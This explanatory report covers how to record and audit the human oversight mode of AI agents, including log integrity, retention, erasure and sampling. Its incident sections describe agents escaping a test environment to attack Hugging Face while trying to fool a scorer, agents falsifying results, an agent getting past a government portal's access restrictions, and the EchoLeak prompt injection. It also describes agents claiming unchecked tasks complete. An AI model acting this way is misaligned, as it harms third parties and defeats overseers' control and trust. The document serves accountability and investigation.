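A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the software hashes each record, then combines hashes 1 and 2 into one hash and hashes 3 and 4 into another. It combines those two into a single *root* and gives an outsider a copy to keep. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the wholesaler supplies that record, the hash of record 1, and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the outsider's copy.

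Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, and twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576. So the proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The wholesaler's agent makes a million payments in about six months. The company could prove to Halden that one of them is in the log without revealing the others.

However, the proof shows only that this record is in the tree. It can't show that the wholesaler logged every payment.

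### An intact log can still be wrong

A hash chain can't show whether a "supervised" label was true when it was recorded. A hash lodged with an outside party proves only that the label already existed when that party received the hash. An investigator can still use this to rule out later tampering and look instead at the software and the supervisor's whereabouts.

Khan and Kumar K S found similar errors in 45 real sessions with coding agents. The agents requested 3,548 changes to files, 40 of which never succeeded. A log that recorded each change when it was requested would show those 40 as made, and a hash chain would not reveal the error because it only detects later changes to the log.

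An agent's own statements are even less reliable as records. The agents marked 322 tasks complete after editing files, but 186 of those tasks had no check between the edit and the claim of completion. Many of the 186 may have been finished properly, and the figure depends on a rule-based classifier that made some errors. But an agent's claim that a user approved an action should be treated with the same caution as its claim that a task is complete.

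### Writing the record where permission is enforced

The logged mode should come from the software that decides whether an action may go ahead. If the wholesaler's payment gateway reads the mode, applies it and logs it in one step, the logged mode will match the one it enforced.

The timing of each record also matters. Sharif's format marks each record as written before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, it requires a record of the decision to allow a payment before the payment happens, and expects a record of the result afterwards. If the result record is missing, the payment may have failed or the system may have crashed. If there is a result but no earlier decision record, the payment may have bypassed the check.

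A false "before" label would break the format's rules, but the ordinary timestamp may not expose it, because it gives the time of the event, not the time the record was written. In Sharif's example, the record of a £500 transfer is labelled "after", yet its timestamp is 890 milliseconds before the transfer finished. A timestamp authority's signature would at least prove that the record existed by a certain time.

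The gateway should refuse to pay if it can't write the first record, just as UN rules prevent a car from driving itself without a working recorder. Many products don't work this way. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* explains that audit logging in Agent Mesh, the company's software for running AI agents, is on by default, but administrators can switch it off for each component. The software then still applies its access rules to decide who may use which tools, but it doesn't record those decisions. It writes only one line to its ordinary log, noting that audit logging is disabled.

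An auditor can't tell from the configuration file whether logging was on, because an environment variable, a setting outside the file, overrides it. The company should treat the "disabled" line as an alarm.

Even with logging on, Agent Mesh recorded refused access as a warning but permitted access as a debug message, the least important category. Companies often discard debug messages to save space. Doing so here would delete the records of permitted access and leave only the refusals, although a separate record would still show that the tool ran.

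### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log may be able to delete or falsify it, by mistake or because an attacker has taken control. The recorder should therefore be a separate program with its own signing key. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes that the platform operating the log should sign the records, so that an agent cannot forge them.

Sharif allows agents with little or no identity checking to write their own records but recommends a separate recorder for others. The log's opening entry should show which arrangement applies. Sharif also argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. This is too optimistic if one company runs both the agent and the recorder, because the engineer who set the €50,000 threshold may also have access to the recorder.

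Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, objects that operators can change the logs they control and that no third party vouches for those logs. Fujitsu's position in the Horizon case shows why this matters in a dispute.

One way to detect missing or altered records is to compare two copies. Sharif recommends a searchable copy for daily use and another that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes, preferably controlled by a compliance team or outside auditor. Software compares the two every hour or every day. An administrator would need access to both copies to hide a change, but the comparison wouldn't detect a record that never reached either.

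### Numbering records and checking a second source

Numbering records consecutively makes some gaps obvious. Agent Mesh gives each audit event the next number in a sequence, so an auditor who finds 8112 followed by 8114 knows to look for 8113. The count starts again whenever the program restarts, so each event also includes a random identifier for that run of the program.

Numbering can't reveal an event that never received a number. It also can't reveal events missing from the end of a run unless something else shows how far the count had reached. Solace relies on the system that stores the logs to protect them from alteration, so an administrator with access to an ordinary store could renumber the events to close a gap. Combining numbers with a hash chain and outside copies makes this much harder.

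The wholesaler needs a source outside its own systems to find payments that the software never logged. It could check the log against its bank statement every day. A payment on the statement with no matching record means a record is missing, even if the log's numbers and hashes are correct.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, apply the same idea to online services. Each service records the request as it received it, so an auditor can compare that record with the agent's. They acknowledge that this won't work if a hostile service refuses to keep a record or if everyone involved colludes.

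The bank statement can't show whether anybody was watching, so the wholesaler needs a second source for the oversight mode, such as the supervisor's sign-in records.

### Two internet drafts

Sharif's format and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture are both described in *Internet-Drafts*, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body for the internet. Neither draft has a dedicated field for the oversight mode.

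Sharif's closest fields are `escalation` and `human_override`. The first records when an agent passes a decision to a person or a higher authority. The second is optional and contains a code for the person, their reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. It isn't clear whether a clerk who accepts a payment unchanged has "intervened" in this sense. A company could also use the format's configuration-change event to record a switch from supervised to unattended operation, including the old and new states and the trigger.

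Two of the format's labels could mislead an auditor. By definition, the compulsory `trust_level` field, which runs from L0 to L4, measures how thoroughly the system has verified the agent's identity, but Sharif at one point describes it as documenting the degree of autonomy. An L4 agent could be waiting for a clerk's approval or running unattended. In the £500 transfer example, the log contains a decision of type "approve", but the agent made that decision itself under a payment policy.

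Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record:

- *interaction records*, which include a person's instructions, approvals and refusals;
- *action records*, which show what the agent did at the point where it took effect;
- *delegation records*, which show the authority one agent gave another;
- *authorization transition records*, which show each change in permission, with the old state, the new state, the trigger and the person or agent responsible.

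An auditor can work out what an agent had permission to do at any moment by reading the authorization transitions in order. A lost entry would undermine this, as it would with mode-change events. Permission also differs from oversight, since an agent with permission to edit a calendar may do so while the user is watching or asleep.

The draft's sample records show how an auditor could use this design. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 using permission to write to the calendar. In another, with the same trace identifier, the user grants that permission at 10:02. The mismatch is presumably accidental, since the records only illustrate the format, but comparing the times in a real log would reveal an action taken before it was approved. The 10:02 approval is also a standing approval, because it changes the agent's permissions instead of accepting one calendar entry.

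Both drafts are individual submissions that no IETF group has adopted, and neither is a standard. Sharif published the first version of one in March 2026, and its August revision expires on 19 February 2027. Kühlewind and Birkholz's September revision of the other expires on 11 March 2027. Sharif intends the format to become a standard, while Kühlewind and Birkholz aim only for an informational document.

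In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* for a session to form a working group on auditing agents, and the IETF declined in July. A company can borrow ideas from either draft now, but the field names will probably change. It should also check the drafts' legal claims against other sources, because Sharif's August revision still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Act applies in full, although the EU had already postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

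### How long records stay useful

A record is useful for as long as someone might discover a mistake or bring a claim. The wholesaler's accountants might find the duplicate Halden payment in March 2027, ten months after it was made, while auditing the previous year. Sharif recommends keeping records for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. The wholesaler's agent is probably in the second group, so its record could have been deleted in November. The legal minimum, where there is one, may also be too short.

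The retention period for a standing approval, a threshold or a mode change should start when the last decision that depended on it is made. Suppose a manager gives a standing approval in January 2025 and an agent relies on it to make a payment in May 2026. If the company deletes every record after 12 months, the approval will be gone four months before the payment.

Logs can lose evidence within hours. Of the 45 sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 19 lasted more than a day. A tool that read only about the last two megabytes of each transcript would miss 48% of the data.

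### Deleting personal data from an unalterable log

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. When no exception applies, deleting a record to comply would break the hash chain.

Sharif's solution is a *tombstone*, an entry that replaces the deleted record. It keeps the original identifier, time and previous hash, and adds the reason for the deletion. Because the contents have changed, the next record's hash no longer matches. The tombstone therefore also stores the original record's hash, and software that checks the chain accepts the break.

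The administrator could use this to commit fraud by replacing the Halden record with a tombstone and citing an erasure request. The log would still pass the check. The tombstone keeps any signature from the original record, but that signature covers the old contents and can't authenticate the new ones. A company that uses tombstones should require a second person to sign each one and keep the erasure request that justified it.

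It's safer to keep personal data in a separate store from the start, as with the bank's loan applicants, and put only a hash of it in the chain. The company can then erase the data without altering the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future formats to allow this, though they point out that even a hash alone reveals when an interaction took place.

A plain hash may not hide the data well enough. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer that calculates 126,000 hashes a second could try them all in a third of a second. The software should add a long random value to the data before hashing it, store that value with the data, and delete the two together.

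This separation also limits the damage if the software records something it shouldn't. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Some of these may be false alarms, but a real password in an unalterable log would be very hard to remove. Their prototype filters out such text before writing anything to the chain and stores no message contents.

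Agent Mesh leaves the details of each tool call out of its audit log. If the wholesaler did the same, an investigator could see that the payment tool ran but not whom it paid or how much. The wholesaler should therefore keep the invoice and a copy of the clerk's screen in the separate store until the period for disputes has passed. It can keep the approver's name there too, with only a code such as "clerk 14" in the chain. Once the wholesaler deletes the name, the log will still show that a person approved the payment, but the wholesaler may no longer be able to find out who.

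## How do investigators and auditors use the record?

Investigators and auditors both need to know whether the oversight mode in force at a decision was the one required. An investigator starts with one decision that went wrong, while an auditor looks at thousands, most of which were probably fine.

### Investigating one decision

The investigator should first establish when the decision was made, because the mode may have changed a minute earlier or later. The investigator should then identify the mode in force at that time, compare it with the required mode, and find out who or what caused any difference. The investigator should ask whether a person could have intervened only after completing these steps. Investigators who begin with that question will probably interview whoever was on duty, who may have had no part in the decision.

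The second Halden payment was unattended, although the policy required a clerk's approval. The administrator's €50,000 threshold had removed the approval step, and the remaining supervision ended when the supervisor left at 09:40.

The record lists only the supervisor as having set the mode, because she made the latest change. But the bank confirmed the payment two seconds after the agent made it, so even if she had stayed at her desk, she would have had only that long to spot a duplicate and press the stop button. The threshold mattered far more, so the investigator should trace every change that made the mode in force differ from the required mode.

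### The evidence investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the wider evidence that an investigation needs. It divides the causes of an incident into system factors, such as the model's training and the code around it; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking an important input. It matches 18 kinds of evidence to these causes. Seven come from activity logs, including prompts, reasoning, actions and timestamps. Four concern the system's documentation, settings and access to the model, and seven concern the agent's tools.

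The 18 items include neither the oversight mode nor a person's approval. The gap is surprising because the framework draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where one established scheme has a separate level for unsafe supervision. The mode would fit best among the contextual factors, which cover the conditions of a particular deployment.

Some of the listed evidence would help an investigator infer the mode. Logs from the code around the model might show whether it requested approval, and change logs might show when a developer altered that code. Ezell and colleagues also point out that users may know which permissions they gave the agent, even if the developer doesn't.

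Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything, so the user could not have approved the disclosure. Ezell and colleagues ask for the activity logs, the model's reasoning, and the history of Microsoft's defences, which would help explain why Copilot followed the hidden instructions. An investigator would still need to ask whether anyone at the affected company was monitoring what Copilot sent out.

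### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research.

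OpenAI dates the first known command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's systems to 16:07 UTC on 11 July. But METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, because its main evidence about the agents, a set of about 1,300 transcripts, gave only approximate start and end times. METR checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.

Neither account states which oversight mode applied to the agents. Staff are unlikely to have approved each decision, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Monitoring software could have alerted staff, but OpenAI did not discover the attack of 11–13 July until a week after it ended. The agents were therefore probably unattended when they attacked.

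The required oversight mode is harder to establish. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its report describes the technical limits on the agents in much more detail than the role staff were supposed to play, so an outsider can't tell whether leaving the agents unattended complied with the rules.

The test also ran without auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Flagging them might have stopped the attack, but it would not have put a person in charge of each action.

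Investigators next need to establish who allowed the agents to run. OpenAI had taken a compromised server offline on 5 July, and METR reports that the company approved restarting experiments on 7 July. METR doesn't name the person who approved the restart.

What that person knew is just as important. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using a shared server as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Yet OpenAI says that when it was repairing the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. A record of what the approver saw on 7 July would show whether the June finding had reached them.

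A person could probably have intervened, since staff knew about the suspicious activity two weeks before the attack and were able to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites the technical report as evidence that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the staff on duty on 27 June had seen agents probing an internal network, and the danger is much easier to recognise after an attack on another company.

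METR's review could not settle this because it was limited to seven questions OpenAI had agreed to, about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. It did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident.

METR also couldn't establish why many of the agents stopped. A large share of those on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, went silent at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but doesn't know whether it was a person, a time limit or a fault. This is a serious gap for an investigator studying human oversight, and logging the cause of each stop would have closed it.

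### What the records settled

From the messages and transcripts, investigators could establish much more about the agents than about the people. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

The transcripts also led to a different account of the agents' motives. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's post-mortem, described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR could read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, a motive that Hugging Face's logs alone could not have shown.

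METR checked how complete its evidence was by looking for the action that had produced each of 100 random messages. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained results the agents had falsified, though METR found only small tests of the technique.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was also one of the two in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied but could not rule it out.

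Identifying the source of the attack on Hugging Face took nine days from the first known command on its systems, and four from the company's announcement of the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company could have made the connection so quickly from its own logs, so a record should contain identifiers that an outside organisation can match against its own records.

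OpenAI has since described a procedure in which the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. To check whether staff followed the procedure, an investigator would need the times of the alert, the page, the response and the pause, and the reason for any decision to continue.

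### The Australian portal

In a second incident, it took far longer for the affected organisation to be told. According to Infosecurity Magazine, on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines encountered access restrictions on an Australian government portal and went on to open non-public files. Nobody notified Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, until 10 September, 84 days later.

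The magazine's account doesn't include the oversight mode, so an outsider can't tell whether a user approved the step that bypassed the restriction, watched it happen, or had set the task and left.

It is also unclear how much of the 84 days passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed. The main failure was in monitoring if someone noticed on 9 September, but in telling Services Australia if someone noticed on 19 June. An incident record needs the times of both discovery and notification.

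The log can be deleted during a delay this long. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI's retention periods may be different, but under a 30-day rule, the log from 18 June would be deleted on 18 July, 54 days before Services Australia had any reason to ask for it.

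Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent's task, tools or material make an incident more likely or more severe. That rule would cover an agent with access to a bank account, but might not have covered one doing public research on the cost of medicines. The refusal would have been a better trigger in this case. Whenever an agent meets an access restriction and carries on, the software could keep that session's log until a person reviews it.

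### Checking every decision

An auditor needs a precise requirement to check against. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises keeping a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor agents' actions. This is too vague to audit against because it combines two oversight modes. In an earlier notice, ASD (2026) asks organisations to define explicit limits on what agents may plan and execute on their own. A company could turn those limits into a list of the actions an agent may take and the mode required for each.

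If every record contains the mode in force and the required mode, software can compare them for all of the wholesaler's 2.1 million payments a year. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as when a clerk approved a payment that the policy allowed the agent to make unattended.

The comparison finds a breach only if the software labelled the oversight mode correctly, so the auditor should also check a random sample of the labels against the supervisor's sign-in records.

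Without a recorded mode, the auditor has to reconstruct it for each payment from staff rosters, old settings and interviews. Nobody can do that two million times, so the auditor has to rely on a sample. Suppose that 1% of the payments breached the policy. The chance that a random sample of `n` payments contains no breach is:

`0.99^n`

This first falls below 5% when `n` is 299, so the auditor needs to examine 299 payments for a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. At half an hour each, that would take one person about 150 hours, or four weeks.

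Finding one breach would show that breaches happen, but not how common they are. Finding none would suggest a rate below about 1%, which still allows for up to 21,000 breaches a year. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the auditor needs to check 2,995 payments to have the same chance of finding a breach.

Sampling is especially likely to miss short lapses. Suppose the only breach all year was the supervisor's 25-minute absence, during which the agent made 100 payments. A sample of 299 payments has about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. A search of the recorded modes would find all 100, and their timestamps would show that they were all made in one morning.

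The sample must also be spread at random across the year. If all the breaches happened on one day, an auditor who checks 100 payments from each of three days has less than a 1% chance of picking that day. If the auditor can't establish the mode for 40 of the sampled payments, the auditor should report those 40 separately, because any of them could be a breach.

A company can test whether it is ready for an audit with little effort. Infosecurity Magazine suggests taking one consequential action an agent took last week and using only existing records to explain who the agent was, what it could do and why it had permission. The wholesaler could also look for the oversight mode in force at the time. If its staff can't find the mode for one payment from last week, an auditor is unlikely to find it for 299 payments from last year.

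### Why approval can seem to cause errors

Auditors also look for patterns across incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes analyzing the causes of a single incident from analyzing many incidents together, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. The oversight mode is an obvious variable to compare across incidents, but a simple comparison can mislead.

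Suppose the wholesaler examines 12,000 payments and finds 30 errors among the 9,000 unattended ones and 30 among the 3,000 that a clerk approved. The error rate is three times as high for the approved payments (1% compared with 0.33%), so a manager might conclude that the clerks are a waste of money.

But the wholesaler may send its difficult invoices to a clerk and leave the ordinary ones to the agent. The totals could then break down like this:

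| Type of invoice | Unattended | Approved by a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 wrong out of 8,500 (0.2%) | 1 wrong out of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Difficult | 13 wrong out of 500 (2.6%) | 29 wrong out of 2,000 (1.45%) |
| All | 30 wrong out of 9,000 (0.33%) | 30 wrong out of 3,000 (1%) |

Approved payments have the lower error rate for both types of invoice. They look worse overall only because two-thirds of them were for difficult invoices, compared with about one in 18 of the unattended payments. At these rates, the wholesaler would expect about 84 errors if it left all 12,000 payments unattended and about 46 if clerks approved them all. Some of the groups had very few errors, so chance could explain part of the difference.

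Investigators can resolve this if the record includes the reason a decision went to a person, such as a risk tier or an unfamiliar supplier. Unattended decisions need to be assessed on the same factors so that investigators can compare the two groups. The software should record each assessment before anyone knows the outcome, because a clerk who has just learned that a payment was wrong may well remember the invoice as difficult.

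Even this comparison leaves out the payments that the clerks stopped. If they rejected 40 bad requests, then 70 of the 3,040 requests they received were wrong (2.3%), and their review reduced the error rate to 1%. An auditor who counts only completed payments will miss most of the benefit of that review.

The wholesaler must also look equally hard for errors in both groups. If its accountants recheck every large payment but few small ones, and clerks approve most of the large ones, they will find a larger share of the errors in the payments clerks approved than in the other group.

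No breakdown will help if every difficult invoice goes to a clerk, because there are no unattended ones to compare. The wholesaler could send a random selection of ordinary invoices for approval and see whether errors fall. Leaving difficult invoices unattended just to measure errors would be reckless, but the agent could propose decisions on them without carrying them out.

### Dividing responsibility

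A record of the mode can't assign shares of the blame, as the jury's task in Benavides v. Tesla showed. It can identify the people who were able to change the outcome and help to establish what they knew. For the second Halden payment, it would lead to these questions:

| Who | What the record contains | What investigators still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Nobody approved the payment | Should the software have continued without an approver? |
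| Whoever chose the mode | The administrator's new threshold and the supervisor's sign-off | Who asked for the higher threshold, and did the supervisor know the agent would keep paying? |
| Operator (the wholesaler) | A policy that required approval and a setting that did not | Why did nobody notice the difference? |
| Developer | The version of the duplicate check | Had the vendor tested it on invoice numbers with an added letter? |

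The administrator may have changed the threshold on the finance director's instructions, so the entry for the change should name the person who authorised it as well as the person who typed it in. The developer's share of responsibility depends partly on what it told the wholesaler. A developer that warned its customers to have a person check similar invoice numbers bears less of it than one that promised to catch every duplicate.

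In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI filled most of these roles. It developed the models, ran the test, decided which safeguards to switch off and approved the restart, so responsibility has to be divided among people inside the company. The on-call staff are easy to blame because the report mentions their advice, but they did not decide to resume testing on 7 July. It would be unfair to blame them without finding out what their alert displayed, what authority they had to stop a test, and who received their findings.

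The oversight mode also does not explain why the agents attacked anyone. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded its models during training for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased over one of the training runs behind the main model. Closer supervision might have stopped the attack, but the developer was responsible for the training whether or not anyone was supervising the agents. Investigators need records of the training data and rewards to examine that training.

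### Who can see the record?

One objection to detailed logs is that they protect organisations more than the people affected by their decisions. The organisation holds the log, so it can search for evidence in its favour and release only that. A more detailed log gives it more to choose from. A person refused a loan may not know the log exists.

The 2026 incidents give this objection some support. Services Australia had not heard of the intrusion, so it could not ask about it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes.

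METR's investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. OpenAI also had help from other outside reviewers, including the security company CrowdStrike, which worked to validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done, according to OpenAI (2026). But OpenAI had brought in all of these reviewers itself, including METR.

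Ezell and colleagues describe the same problem more broadly. When developers keep incident reports to themselves, outsiders can't analyse them or hold anyone accountable, and developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. Giving the records to a regulator may not be enough, because its staff may lack the technical knowledge to analyse an incident in depth.

Detailed logs can also count against the organisation that keeps them. The advice of 27 June is among the most damaging facts in the Hugging Face case, and the public knows about it because OpenAI recorded and published it. Records also helped Hugging Face, which used its own to confirm the link to OpenAI on the day OpenAI got in touch.

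The objection is a strong argument for giving people access to the logs, but a weak one for keeping fewer of them, because that would help neither the loan applicant nor the wholesaler's clerk.

Full access is often impractical because a log may contain other customers' data, trade secrets and details about staff. The bank could instead put a short extract in the refusal letter: the time of the decision, the mode in force, the mode required, the main reason, and a reference number for the full record. This would commit the bank to one account of the decision before any dispute began. If the bank wrote that software had decided alone at 02:14, it could hardly claim a year later that an underwriter had.

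An extract could still be false, or could name a reviewer who barely looked at the application. The applicant cannot check this, so someone independent must be able to see the full record. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers publish redacted logs in incident reports and give investigators more complete logs on request. They also suggest secure arrangements for testing the model after severe incidents.

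The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and examine the training data. To answer questions about oversight, these researchers would also need records of mode changes, alerts, staff responses and approvals, which METR's terms at OpenAI did not cover.

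Access also has to last long enough to be useful. An organisation that discovers an incident should immediately stop deleting the relevant records, and should keep them for a fixed period after it has told the people affected. If Services Australia had been given six months from the date of the incident, it would have had just over three months left when it was notified, whereas counting from the notification would have given it the full six.
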